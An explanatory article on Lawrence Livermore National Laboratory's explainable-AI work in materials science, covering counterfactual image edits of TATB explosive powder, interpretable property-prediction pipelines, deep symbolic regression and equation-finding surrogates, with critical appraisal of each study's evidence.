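# Lawrence Livermore's research on explainable AI for physics and materials science

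## Why Livermore scientists want models they can explain

Explainable AI is research into methods for showing people how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. This is hardest with neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training on examples. A large network has millions or billions of these settings. Anyone with the model's file can read them, but they do not correspond to anything a scientist would recognise, such as temperature or grain size. Researchers therefore call the network opaque, or a black box.

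Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), in California, has published on the problem since at least 2019. The laboratory dates from 1952 and designs nuclear weapons, and it lists an annual assessment of the active US stockpile among its core duties (LLNL, 2025). According to LLNL's *Lab at a Glance* (2025), it has 9,340 employees and annual operating costs of $3.45 billion. It also runs the National Ignition Facility (NIF), where 192 lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen until the atoms fuse, and El Capitan, the world's top-ranked supercomputer in late 2025.

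### The feedstock project and the fusion team

Much of the work on explanation grew out of a project on feedstocks, the powders, crystals and polymers from which LLNL makes components. A finished part's performance depends largely on microscopic features of its feedstock, but the connection is hard to establish. In the project's final report, *Accelerating Feedstock Optimization Using Computer Vision, Machine Learning, and Data Analysis Techniques*, Han attributed years of trial and error partly to materials scientists not knowing which features to adjust.

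Thomas Yong-Jin Han, a materials scientist, led the project and focused it on high explosives. The team trained models to predict the strength of compressed explosive from electron-microscope images of the powder. On average, their error was 24% lower than that of methods representing experts' usual practice. Data were scarce and expensive. Each strength measurement applied to a whole production batch, or lot, so every image of that lot shared the same number. Even when a network predicts a lot's strength correctly, researchers may not know which feature of the powder is responsible.

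Han's colleagues on the project included Anna Hiszpanski, also a materials scientist, and Brian Gallagher, who leads a group in LLNL's Center for Applied Scientific Computing. Bhavya Kailkhura and Shusen Liu co-wrote much of the project's work on explanation. A team list in Bremer's *Cognitive Simulations and Virtual Diagnostics to Drive High Repetition Rate Laser Facilities* (2022) shows that Liu also belonged to a second group. This group works on fusion and on visualizing scientific data. Its members have included the computer scientists Peer-Timo Bremer, Jayaraman Thiagarajan and Rushil Anirudh and the physicist Brian Spears. Spears is now technical director of the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's main AI programme, according to ORNL's *Brian Spears PhD*.

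In June 2020, the fusion researchers announced a neural network that reproduces in a fraction of a second what a numerical simulator of NIF experiments takes half an hour to compute. LLNL's *Deep learning-based surrogate models outperform simulators and could hasten scientific discoveries* describes how the network first compresses images and other measurements into a latent space, a small set of numbers that represents them all together. One part of the system predicts the results of an experiment from its settings. Another part works backwards from the predicted results to the settings, and training pushes the two to agree. The team found that this made the model more accurate and let it learn from less data. Bremer hoped the model would also help to show why NIF simulations and experiments disagree, which scientists did not fully understand and which fast predictions alone do not explain.

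### Four claims about explanation

Members of the feedstock team make the case for explanation in *Explainable machine learning in materials science* (Zhong, Gallagher, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a review for materials scientists. Gallagher and Hiszpanski make it more informally in interviews for *Explainable artificial intelligence can enhance scientific workflows* (Bandari, 2023). Together, the two sources contain four claims: that an explanation justifies trust in a model, exposes errors, suggests hypotheses, and shows scientists what to change. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

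Gallagher told LLNL that very little theory guides machine learning. Researchers train a model, test it in the situations they care about, and "it either works or it doesn't". Gallagher said scientists find this unsatisfying because by nature they want explanations. That preference doesn't settle whether a given model deserves their trust, and the review makes a better argument for explanations. A test score describes how a model performs on data like its training data, but materials scientists often want to use the model on different data. This difference, called a distribution shift, can ruin the predictions of a model with an excellent score. If an explanation shows that the model relies on features that agree with known physics, scientists have some reason besides the score to trust it.

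Some philosophers of science doubt that scientists must be able to explain a model to trust it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that opacity is a serious problem when scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself. But Duede argues that opacity doesn't affect the justification when the output only leads scientists to an idea that they then establish by other means. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, goes further. Writing about models that generate protein structures and weather forecasts, Rathkopf argues that even an opaque and error-prone model can yield knowledge, provided researchers use what they already know to filter or qualify its outputs. Rathkopf thinks such filters are possible only where the science is already mature, which may not be the case for Livermore researchers trying to invent a material.

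A track record can also earn trust, given enough trials. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reported that a later LLNL model gave the NIF experiment of December 2022 a 74% chance of ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver. The experiment succeeded, but one success is weak evidence that 74% was the right figure. A few hundred forecasts and outcomes would be much stronger evidence of the model's accuracy, even without an explanation of the network, but nobody has that many ignition experiments to compare. The case for basing trust on explanation is strongest when, as here, trials are few and a mistake would have serious consequences.

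The review gives a clear example of how explanations can help find errors. Oviedo and colleagues trained a network to sort thin films by crystal symmetry from their X-ray diffraction patterns, then made heat maps showing which parts of an input most influenced a prediction. The map for one misclassified film looked more like the average map for the wrong class than the average for the right one. This led the researchers back to their samples, where they found mixed crystal phases and too few examples of some classes. They proposed using purer samples and more data. Mistakes can also be found without explanations. Members of the Livermore team photographed the same material under different settings, compared the outputs, and discovered that darker microscope images led to higher strength predictions. Finding an error is easier than repairing it. As Rathkopf points out, nobody can trace a neural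 network's mistake to one faulty setting and correct it there.

The review supports its claim about hypotheses with an example from chemistry. Raccuglia and colleagues trained an opaque model to predict which reactions would form crystals of a certain family of compounds. Its recommendations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for human intuition. They then trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to imitate the model, and drew hypotheses from the branches. One hypothesis that chemists could test was that certain small amines, a class of nitrogen compounds, need longer reaction times and an absence of competing sodium ions.

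Duede's second example comes from mathematics. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict the signature, an algebraic quantity, from geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians then measured how sensitive it was to each input, narrowed the search to three geometric quantities, and used these to form a conjecture. Duede argues, correctly, that a proof does not depend on the network. But the sensitivity measurement was itself an explanation of the network, and the mathematicians used it to choose what to conjecture. The example suggests that explaining a network can help researchers find a result even if they don't need the explanation to justify it.

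The remaining claim is that explanations show scientists what to change. Whether scientists need such guidance depends on the job. Suppose chemists have a list of ten thousand molecules and can make and measure only fifty. They need only an accurate model to rank the list. They will learn the properties of the fifty by measuring them. If the model ranked some good molecules too low, the chemists miss an opportunity but don't end up believing anything false.

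Hiszpanski told LLNL that people who develop a new material usually want some property outside the norm, "ultrahigh or ultralow", and that the hard part is working out how to change the chemistry to get it. Ranking existing candidates does not help if none of them is good enough. A counterfactual explanation might help, since it is a small change to an input that would give a different, specified prediction. In LLNL's example, a network altered an image of explosive powder to raise the predicted strength, and the grains in the altered image were smaller.

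This is the most persuasive of the four claims, but it also requires the most from the model. A regressor learns correlations, so a feature associated with strength in the training data may not cause it. A material with an extreme property is also likely to lie outside the training data, where predictions are least reliable. Hiszpanski said that explanations "can help build confidence", but that people still have to work out how to make the material and then make it.

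### The argument in 2026

Recent advocates of explainable AI argue that it can help scientists learn physics from a model as well as check it. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) call this approach "learning from the learners". They are engineers at the University of Michigan, the University of Washington and the National University of Singapore, and none of them works at LLNL. They note that AI now outperforms people at several scientific tasks, and reason that if a network has learned regularities in nature that human theories lack, explaining the network is a way to extract them.

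Two of their three areas of application, discovery and optimization, match the claims about hypotheses and about what to change. They also add evidence for the claim about what to change. Researchers working on turbulent flow control used an explanation method to identify the most important structures in the flow, then trained a controller to act on them. This reduced drag more effectively than training the controller to minimize drag directly. That improvement is stronger support than a scientist's report of feeling better informed.

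Their third area is certification, the approval of a model for use where failure is dangerous. Vinuesa and colleagues want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They propose a framework for this but do not report testing it. They concede that a perfect model would not need to be understood, and warn that explanations can give people a false sense that they know what a model computes. But David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone in *AI's black box problem* that reproducibility matters more than interpretability.

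### What counts as an explanation

The word "explanation" has so far covered several different things, which Zhong and colleagues help separate in their 2022 review. They use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably because, they say, materials scientists have enough jargon already, but they do distinguish explanations by where they come from. Post hoc explanations, such as the heat maps of diffraction patterns, come from a tool outside the model after it has been trained. An intrinsically explainable model has parts, such as its equation or its rules, that a person can understand directly.

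The second definition requires only part of a model to be understandable, so some neural networks meet it. SchNet, a network for predicting the properties of molecules and crystals, has one layer that represents atoms and further blocks that represent the interactions between them. A chemist can see why its designers built it that way but may still have no idea how it arrived at a particular prediction. The review calls a model "transparent" only if every component is understandable. Such models are rare among the most accurate ones, which are usually the hardest to explain.

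Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all its inputs. An engineer who wants to know why a model rejected one sample needs a local explanation. Raccuglia and colleagues needed a global one, because a chemical hypothesis has to hold for more than one reaction. Local explanations are easily mistaken for global ones. For example, a heat map for a single image doesn't prove that the model relies on the same feature in the next image.

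The decision tree in the chemistry study and the fusion team's fast network are both called "surrogates", but they serve different purposes. The fusion network is a simulation surrogate, a fast replacement for a slow physics simulation, and may itself be opaque. The decision tree is an explanatory surrogate, a simple, readable model trained to imitate an opaque one. A scientist could build an explanatory surrogate of a simulation surrogate, but it would be two steps away from the original physics. Even one step relies on the assumption, which Zhong and colleagues make explicit, that two models that behave alike have learned similar things.

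### Cats, whiskers and powder

Most of the standard explanation methods come from research on photographs, and they transfer badly to materials. Gallagher told LLNL that this is because cats and bicycles have naturally distinct parts, such as whiskers and wheels. If a heat map highlights the whiskers, a viewer can immediately see what the network has picked up and judge whether it is a sensible clue. A micrograph of powder shows a great many grains, none of them special, so highlighting some of them doesn't help the viewer understand what the network has picked up.

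Methods that build explanation into the network have the same problem. The review describes one that trains each of a network's internal filters to respond to a single part of an object, such as an animal's head. But in many materials, isolated objects mean little, and the statistics of the whole image matter, such as the spread of grain sizes or the amount of empty space. The labels are also less helpful. Anyone can see the cat in a photograph labeled "cat", but a micrograph of a powder is labeled with the strength of its entire lot, which doesn't indicate which grains, or even which of the lot's images, account for that strength.

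Gallagher's point does not hold for every material. Kondo and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, trained a network to predict how well a ceramic conducts ions. Their heat maps showed that the network associated voids with low conductivity and flat, defect-free areas with high conductivity, in agreement with earlier experiments. A heat map can highlight a void because the void occupies a specific part of the image. Grain size is a property of all the grains together, so a researcher has to change the whole image to show its effect.

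## Asking what change would make a material stronger

To show how grain size affects a prediction, a researcher needs a program that can redraw a micrograph with smaller grains without changing anything else. A program that can change pixels freely can often alter the network's prediction by adjusting thousands of them, each too slightly for a person to notice. The result, called an adversarial example, fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation because a small change has produced a different, specified prediction. But a person comparing the two images sees no difference, and so learns nothing about what the network relies on.

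### Eyeglasses and old age

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, avoided this problem by using a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make the changes. A GAN has two parts that are trained against each other. One generates images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. After training, the generator can turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and changing the numbers slightly produces a slightly different realistic image. Liu and colleagues adjusted these numbers, rather than the pixels, until a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gave the answer they wanted. They kept the edit small by penalizing differences from the original image.

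They tried this on handwritten digits. Starting from a 9, the search reached images that the classifier labeled 2 or 6, and on the way the 9 turned into a 0. But the generator's ten input numbers had no names, so a viewer could see the digit change but not tell which property had changed.

For photographs of celebrities, the team used AttGAN, a GAN that edits an existing picture according to named attributes such as hair color or eyeglasses. The classifier sorted faces into young and old and was right about 91% of the time. AttGAN can also age a face directly, such as by adding wrinkles, so Liu and colleagues locked the age attribute and let the search change the other 12. They show three women whom the classifier had labeled young, and in each case the edited face that it labeled old had eyeglasses. The team then checked the training photographs and found that eyeglasses were much more common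 among people labeled old.

The explanation was correct about the classifier, but wearing glasses doesn't make a person older. This mistake is obvious with faces because everyone knows how people age, but a similar one could easily go unnoticed with a powder.

### Thirty lots and four attributes

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Uncovering Actionable Scientific Insights for Materials Discovery*, applied the method to TATB, an explosive that can withstand extreme conditions without detonating. They had 69,894 electron-microscope images from 30 lots, and kept 59,690 after removing those with black margins or other flaws. Each lot's strength was its peak stress in a compression test.

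Materials scientists looked at images of each lot and scored it from 0 to 1 on four attributes:

- **Size:** how large the crystals are on average.
- **Porosity:** how many small holes their surfaces have.
- **Polydispersity:** how much the crystals vary in size.
- **Facetness:** whether they have flat faces that meet at angles, or look rounded.

These scores are rough. *Predicting Compressive Strength of Consolidated Molecular Solids Using Computer Vision* (Gallagher, Rever and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar exercise with the same 30 lots. Two experts looked at about ten images per lot, and the standard deviation between their scores averaged 0.11. In both studies, each score applied to a whole lot, so a network learning what porosity looks like had only 30 porosity scores to learn from, spread over almost 60,000 images.

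Liu and colleagues trained a regressor that predicts a lot's strength from one image, and an editor, again AttGAN, that redraws an image to match a given set of attribute scores. The team had also tried to generate micrographs from scratch but failed, probably because they had too little data. Editing is easier because the original image supplies most of the detail.

Three materials scientists had trouble telling the edited images from real ones, and agreed that the edits showed the intended changes, except for facetness. When the editor made crystals more faceted, it also made them smaller and more varied in size. The team suspected that these attributes depend on each other in the powder itself, in which case more data might not separate them.

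### Testing forwards and searching backwards

The forward test changes one attribute and records how the prediction changes. The team made 11 versions of one image, with the size score running from 0 to 1 and the other three scores fixed, and ran the regressor on each. They repeated this for every image in a lot because predictions vary from image to image. The test shows how size affects the prediction, but it becomes impractical when several attributes change together because the number of combinations grows quickly.

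The backward search starts from a strength that the scientist wants and looks for the smallest change in the attributes that would produce it. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

λ·|p − R(G(I; A′))| + ‖A − A′‖₁

I is the original image and A is its four attribute scores. A′ is the new set of scores, which the search can adjust. G is the editor, so G(I; A′) is the edited image, and R is the regressor, so R(G(I; A′)) is the strength it predicts for that image. The target strength is p. The last term, ‖A − A′‖₁, adds up how much the four scores have changed, whether up or down. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much missing the target counts relative to changing the attributes.

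In an example with invented numbers, the regressor predicts 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi) for an image, and the target is 1,800 psi. The image scores 0.7 for size, 0.3 for porosity, 0.4 for polydispersity and 0.5 for facetness, and λ is 0.01.

| Invented edit | Predicted strength (psi) | λ × distance from target | Change in scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
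| Size to 0.4 | 1,780 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Size to 0.5, porosity to 0.6, polydispersity to 0.7 | 1,800 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Reducing size alone gives the lowest total, even though it misses the target by 20 psi. If λ were 0.1, that miss would add 2.0 to the total instead of 0.2, and the edit with three changes would have the lowest total. So the "smallest change" depends partly on the value of λ that the researchers choose.

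The actual search uses gradient descent instead of working through a list of candidates. Because both networks are differentiable, the computer can calculate how a slight change in each score would affect the total. It moves the scores a little in the direction that lowers the total, then recalculates and repeats. Liu and colleagues added up absolute changes because this favors edits that leave some attributes alone, which are easier to understand.

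*Actionable Attribution Maps for Scientific Machine Learning* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020), a shorter workshop paper, presents only the backward search. The search penalizes changes to the image, as in the work on faces, rather than changes to the attributes. This should matter most for porosity, because pores take up very few pixels. Adding them therefore incurs only a small image penalty, whereas making every crystal smaller alters much of the picture. An attribute penalty is the same for a 0.3 change in either score. Yet for the three lots shown in both papers, the reported changes went in the same directions.

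### Smaller crystals and the question of pores

Crystal size gave the clearest result. In the forward test, larger crystals lowered the predicted strength of all three lots the team plotted (one strong, one average and one weak). In the backward search, the team found that reducing crystal size was the most effective way to raise the predicted strength. LLNL says that large particles in the edited images broke into pieces and even smaller grains filled the empty spaces.

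More faceted crystals also raised the predicted strength, but the editor could not increase facetness without shrinking the crystals, so the benefit may come from size, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Changing only polydispersity (the variation in crystal size) produced no clear trend, but the backward search consistently increased it to get a stronger material. Both findings can be true, since the effect of polydispersity may depend on the other attributes.

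Porosity had no consistent effect in the forward test, and in one lot its effect was also too small to matter in the backward search. This is surprising, because Gallagher and colleagues had concluded from the same 30 lots that surface texture and porosity matter more than crystal size. They blurred the images just enough to remove fine details such as pores, then gave them to a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees. Its predictions fell for three strong lots but hardly changed for two weak ones, which had few fine details to lose. They also found, without using a predictive model, that lots with more fine detail tended to be stronger.

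Their direct measurements of crystal size support the same conclusion. One of the strong lots, M, consisted mostly of small crystals, and the weak lot N mostly of large ones, as Liu and colleagues' results would suggest. But another strong lot, AP, had about as few small crystals as the weak lot E, so size alone can't explain the difference in strength between those two.

A third Livermore group, Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues (2021), compared the powder with everyday textures in *Explaining neural network predictions of material strength*. They took 5,640 photographs that other researchers had sorted into 47 named textures and ran them through a network trained on the TATB images. They recorded the network's internal response at the most influential spot in each picture and calculated which textures most resembled the powder in strong and weak lots. "Dotted" and "perforated" were associated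 with high strength, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.78, while "braided" and "stratified" were associated with low strength, at −0.91 each. Palmer and colleagues suggest that the dots correspond to tiny pits in the crystals and the long lines to cracks.

This weakly supports Gallagher's conclusion about pores. "Flecked" had a correlation of 0.81 and "freckled" had one of −0.88, so the texture names are a poor guide to what the network was detecting. The formula that Palmer and colleagues give also compares strength with distance from a texture, so a high score means a close match only if they reversed the sign. Their description of the method doesn't mention doing this.

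The disagreement over porosity may come from how Liu and colleagues set up their study. They shrank their images to about a quarter of the original width, which could have erased the smallest pores. Gallagher and colleagues found that the finest details were the most informative, and that experts' overall porosity scores missed them. Because Liu and colleagues' editor learned porosity from scores of that kind, their result shows that the regressor did not respond consistently to the editor's version of porosity, but real pores could still matter.

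### Whether the advice is about the powder

Liu and colleagues call their findings "actionable scientific insights". To support that claim, the regressor must be accurate on powders it has not encountered before, including the hypothetical ones that the editor generates. The preprint's average error of 3.07% does not measure this, because the team calculated it from 5,969 held-out images that came from the same 30 lots as the 53,721 training images. A network that learns to recognise a lot by its appearance can repeat the strength it learned for that lot. The team also used the held-out images to decide when to stop training, and neighboring microscope images overlapped slightly, so some held-out images may have shared an edge with training images.

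Gallagher and colleagues ran the harder test by training a network on 29 lots, predicting the strength of the remaining one, and repeating this for each lot. The average error was 10%, compared with 26% for always guessing the average strength, which shows that the images contain information that carries over to new lots. The result also suggests that an error of 3.07% is far too optimistic for a new powder, although the two teams used different networks.

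This weakness affects the explanations too. Suppose the search starts with an image from a weak lot and makes the crystals smaller. The edited image may resemble a strong lot that the regressor has memorized, and the predicted strength will then rise whether or not crystal size made that lot strong. With only 30 lots, many other properties could vary along with size. Since the search can change only the four attributes that experts chose, it can't reveal whether the regressor relies on something else, such as image brightness.

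The editor also introduces error. When it redraws an image using the lot's existing scores, nothing should change, but the prediction still shifts slightly, usually without any difference people can see. Liu and colleagues call these shifts minor. But adversarial examples are useless as explanations because they, too, alter predictions through changes people can't see, and using a GAN only reduces this problem.

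When the team discussed the results with specialists, they learned that the recommended change, making the crystals smaller, was already common practice for samples that were too weak. The method shows that the regressor's predictions depend on crystal size in the way specialists would expect, although Liu and colleagues write that it "explicitly confirms the impact of the crystal sizes". This agreement is a reason to trust the regressor a little more, but the specialists did not learn what to do from it. A recommendation that they doubted and that then worked would be better evidence of insight.

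*Attribution-Driven Explanation of the Deep Neural Network Model* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the paper, appeared in *ACS Omega* with Xiaoting Zhong as an additional author. The new title no longer mentions actionable insights or discovery and describes the work as an explanation of the model, which is more accurate. In its 2023 article, LLNL presents it as an advantage that the team could predict a modified powder's strength without making the powder. Neither the article nor the preprint reports anyone later making a powder to match an edited image and compressing it.

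### Checking the advice outside the model

In a Spanish study of catalysts, *Explainable artificial intelligence for materials discovery*, Vassilev-Galindo and LLorca (2025) did check their counterfactuals, though by calculation. They looked for materials to speed up two reactions, one that produces hydrogen and one used to generate energy from it. The usual catalysts contain platinum, which is expensive, according to *A cheaper catalyst for producing energy from hydrogen*, from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

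The researchers started with adsorption energies, which measure how strongly a surface holds the atoms and molecules in a reaction. They calculated them with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. Slides from the University of Navarra (2026) show that the inputs described each surface's geometry, its electronic properties and how much it was stretched or compressed. The team used DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals for the same input. Since the inputs were already physical quantities, the researchers needed no image editor and no expert to score anything by eye.

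A counterfactual in this form is a list of desirable properties, and there may be no material that has them all. Vassilev-Galindo and LLorca then found real candidate materials with properties close to their targets and checked them with density functional theory. They also compared the original materials, the counterfactuals and the candidates to work out which features had made the difference, and found some apparently unimportant ones among them.

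This is a better test than the TATB study had, because the calculation does not depend on the machine-learning model and so could have exposed the model's errors about a candidate. But the training data came from the same theory as the calculation, so the check can't reveal errors in the theory itself. A good adsorption energy also does not guarantee that a catalyst will work well or last. The corresponding test for the powder would be to make a new lot to the search's specifications and measure its strength.

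Livermore is now a partner in MIRAGE (Microstructure Insights through Reliable/Interpretable AI and Guided Experiments), a project that plans to combine explanations with experiments. It studies how metals wear out under repeated loads and how some tiny cracks heal themselves. The lead investigator is Rémi Dingreville of Sandia National Laboratories, according to *MIRAGE* (2025), an entry from SciDAC, the US Department of Energy's scientific computing programme. Sandia's own publication, Sandia Lab News, reports that the department has awarded the team $10 million and describes the project as part of the same national push as the Genesis Mission.

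Argonne National Laboratory's *AI unlocks new possibilities for materials design* says the researchers will first build a library of the basic mechanisms that drive fatigue. They will then use interpretable models to find physical patterns in the data, suggest causes and propose experiments to test them. Argonne's Mathew Cherukara will lead work on an AI agent that coordinates the simulations and experiments and chooses the next steps as results come in. An experiment could show that an explanation is wrong about the material even if it describes the model correctly. Argonne's and Sandia's accounts of the project describe its aims and methods but include no results.

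## Building simpler models and finding equations

The searches for stronger TATB changed the regressor's input but left the regressor itself opaque. Scientists who can choose their own model may prefer one with parts they can understand. Livermore researchers have tried to build such models for large tables of chemical data, measurements that might follow a short formula, and simulations too slow to run repeatedly.

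### A separate model for each class of compound

In *Reliable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Accelerated Material Discovery*, Kailkhura, Gallagher and colleagues (2019) used 228,573 compounds from a database of properties calculated with density functional theory. They described each compound by 145 attributes of its composition and used these attributes to predict five properties. One was the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, which is zero in metals and large in insulators.

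The team first trained a single model in the usual way, using gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model's R² for band gap was 0.89. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average, so a perfect model gets 1, guessing the average gets 0, and anything worse is negative.

But about 94% of the compounds had no band gap, so a model could get a high R² largely by recognizing those. When the team scored three classes of compound separately, R² was −0.13 for the 1% with the largest gaps, often the compounds that materials scientists want.

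Their alternative has four steps:

1. Divide each property's values into three classes.
2. Train a classifier to predict a compound's class, using a balanced sample so that it can't succeed by always choosing the most common one.
3. Train a separate regressor for each class.
4. Add the predictions for all five properties to the original 145 attributes, and train the regressors again.

The last step helps because the properties are correlated, so a rough estimate of one gives information about another. The band gap results, given as average errors in electronvolts (eV), show the effect of each change.

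| Band gap | Share of compounds | Single model | Separate models | Separate models sharing predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 94% | error 0.02, R² 1.0 | error 0.01, R² 1.0 | error 0.01, R² 1.0 |
| Middle class | 5% | error 0.49, R² 0.55 | error 0.62, R² 0.37 | error 0.49, R² 0.51 |
| Largest | 1% | error 0.77, R² −0.13 | error 0.81, R² −0.43 | error 0.70, R² −0.24 |

Splitting the model made predictions worse for both of the rarer classes, but sharing predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy. For the rarest class, the final pipeline had a lower average error than the single model but also a lower (worse) R². R² uses squared errors, which give large mistakes more weight, so the final pipeline was probably closer on most of these compounds but further off on a few.

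Kailkhura and colleagues conclude that a user "can achieve high accuracy without sacrificing explainability". This is fair for the other four properties, which the pipeline predicted about as well as the single model or better, but it is not true of the largest band gaps, where always guessing the class average would have given smaller squared errors. The team acknowledges that collecting more data may be the only solution when a class is this rare.

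The paper puts the middle band gap class between 0 and 0.4 eV, but the reported R² and squared error imply a variance of about 1.1, and values in that range can't have a variance above 0.04. The class was probably much wider. The R² of 1.0 for the first class means little if every compound in it has a gap of exactly zero, because there would be no variation to predict.

### Explaining a prediction by similar compounds

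The pipeline's "simpler" models are still made of boosted trees, and nobody can read one from start to finish. The pipeline mostly offers post hoc explanations, such as a ranking of attributes by how much the model used them. For band gap, the top attributes concerned the melting temperature, electronegativity and volume per atom of a compound's elements, all of which scientists already knew to be correlated with band gap.

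For formation energy, the top attribute was thermodynamic stability. This is less informative than it seems, because stability is calculated from formation energies. Using the prediction for one property to help predict another improves accuracy, but the model's explanation for a prediction can then be based on another of its predictions.

The pipeline also justifies each prediction by listing similar compounds that chemists have already made. The team used it to search 4,500 undiscovered compounds for solar cell materials, which need a band gap of about 0.9 to 1.7 eV, and found 221 candidates that were also likely to be stable. For one candidate, Cs₄CrSe₄, the most similar known compound was Cs₂MnSe₂. A chemist can use the known compound to judge whether the prediction is plausible and make a first guess at the crystal structure. This seems more useful than a ranking of 145 attributes, although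 the paper does not report anyone making the candidates.

Similarity is also the basis of the pipeline's trust score:

T = 1 − d_same / (d_same + d_other)

Here d_same is the compound's average distance from known compounds in its predicted class, and d_other is its average distance from nearby compounds in other classes. If d_same is 0.1 and d_other is 0.3, then T = 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. A score below 0.5 means the compound is closer to other classes than to its predicted class.

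The team proposed the trust score because the classifier's own confidence was misleading. The classifier predicted with 99.8% confidence that MgC₂ had no band gap, but the true value was 2.67 eV. The trust score was only 0.27 for that prediction, compared with 0.80 for rhodium, which the classifier got right with similar confidence.

This is promising, but the main comparison covers only four compounds, three predicted incorrectly and one correctly. The incorrect predictions scored between 0.27 and 0.43. The team's six highlighted solar cell candidates scored between 0.49 and 0.59, closer to the incorrect predictions than to rhodium. To find out how reliable a score of 0.55 is, the team would need to check how often predictions with that score are correct, over thousands of compounds.

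### Searching for a formula

When a scientist has only a few variables and suspects that a simple law relates them, a formula may be a better model than any collection of decision trees. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, choosing both its structure and its constants. The traditional method is genetic programming, which starts with a population of formulas and repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones.

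In *Deep Symbolic Regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) replaced this process with a neural network that proposes formulas. They describe this as using "a large model to search the space of small models". The network can remain opaque because the scientist only needs to read the formula it finds.

The network generates a formula as a tree, one symbol at a time. To produce sin(cx)/log(y), it begins with ÷, which needs two inputs. For the first input, it chooses sin, then × inside the sine, then c and x to multiply together. For the second input, it chooses log, then y. When choosing log, the network receives ÷ and sin as context, the symbols above and beside log in the tree. The previous symbol, x, would be less helpful because it is in a different branch.

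The researchers can rule out unwanted formulas by setting the probability of a symbol to zero. They didn't allow a sine inside a cosine, for example, because such expressions almost never occur in science. Once a formula is complete, a separate program finds the value of c that fits the data best, and the formula receives a score:

R = 1 / (1 + NRMSE)

NRMSE is the formula's typical error divided by the standard deviation of the actual values. A perfect formula scores 1, while one that always gives the average has an NRMSE of 1 and scores 0.5.

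Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the network to raise its average score. But a scientist needs one excellent formula, so Petersen and colleagues trained the network only on the best fraction of each batch. If it proposed 1,000 formulas and the fraction was 5%, it would learn from the top 50.

They tested the method on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs for each, and counted only exact matches. It recovered the right formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 73.9% for Eureqa, then the leading commercial program, and 60.1% for genetic programming. When the same network was trained on its average score instead of its best formulas, the rate was 46.7%.

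Results varied widely by formula. The method found √x in 96% of runs and Eureqa never found it, but Eureqa found log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) in 85% of runs, compared with 35% for the method. No method found x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y. The team also tuned the method's settings on two of the 12 formulas, which could have raised its average score a little.

### How the method compares now

In 2021, the Livermore team added genetic programming to refine the network's proposals. *A Neural-Guided Dynamic Symbolic Network for Exploring Mathematical Expressions from Data* (2023) calls this hybrid the state of the art. Livermore's next version, uDSR (2022), combines five strategies, including a network trained in advance on many other formulas. The team released its code, and *SR-Scientist* (2025) uses a current version from the GitHub repository deep-symbolic-optimization.

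The original method has performed much worse in independent tests. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) ran each program with its default settings on 1,000 secret formulas. Deep symbolic regression recovered none, while PySR, a popular genetic programming tool, recovered 29%. On a measure that gives credit for correct parts of a formula, deep symbolic regression scored 0.28, barely ahead of a linear equation at 0.25. Tuning might have helped. Petersen and colleagues had also given their network a suitable set of symbols for each problem, but a scientist with new data does not know in advance which symbols are suitable.

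Livermore's methods compared more favorably in *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 methods three hours on each of 50 problems. uDSR ranked third for numerical accuracy, scoring 65 out of 100 on data like the training data and 56 on data outside the training range. DSO, the released Livermore code without uDSR's additions, scored 39 and 34, but it ranked third at matching the true formula, with 43 points to uDSR's 41. Zhang and colleagues had used results from both Livermore methods to help choose the 50 problems, which may have affected the two methods' ranks.

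Numerical accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a formula is right. *ParFam* (2023) reports a similar gap for uDSR, which fitted 82.5% of physics formulas of medium difficulty almost perfectly but recovered only 40%.

Real measurements make the problem worse. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, tested 25 methods, including uDSR, partly on data behind well-known scientific laws. Only one method retrieved a law, and only one law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to how quickly they pulsate. For Kepler's data on six planets, the closest formula to the real law was:

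1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

Here a is a planet's distance from the Sun, on a rescaled axis, and the formula gives the length of its year. The fit is almost perfect, but tanh levels off, so planets beyond a certain distance would all have years of nearly the same length. In reality, the year keeps getting longer with distance. Even when the search returns the wrong formula, as it did here, anyone who knows tanh can see the mistake by reading it, which would be much harder with a neural network.

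### Equations for a compressed simulation

A simulation may track a fluid or plasma at thousands of points, which is far too many variables for this kind of search. Livermore's latent space dynamics identification (LaSDI) compresses the simulation to a few numbers, then finds equations for how they change. The result is a simulation surrogate, like the fusion team's network, but it contains explicit equations.

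In one example from *LaSDI* (2022), the full simulation had 9,216 variables. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, reduced these to three. The usual equation for the compressed numbers is linear:

dz/dt = Az + b

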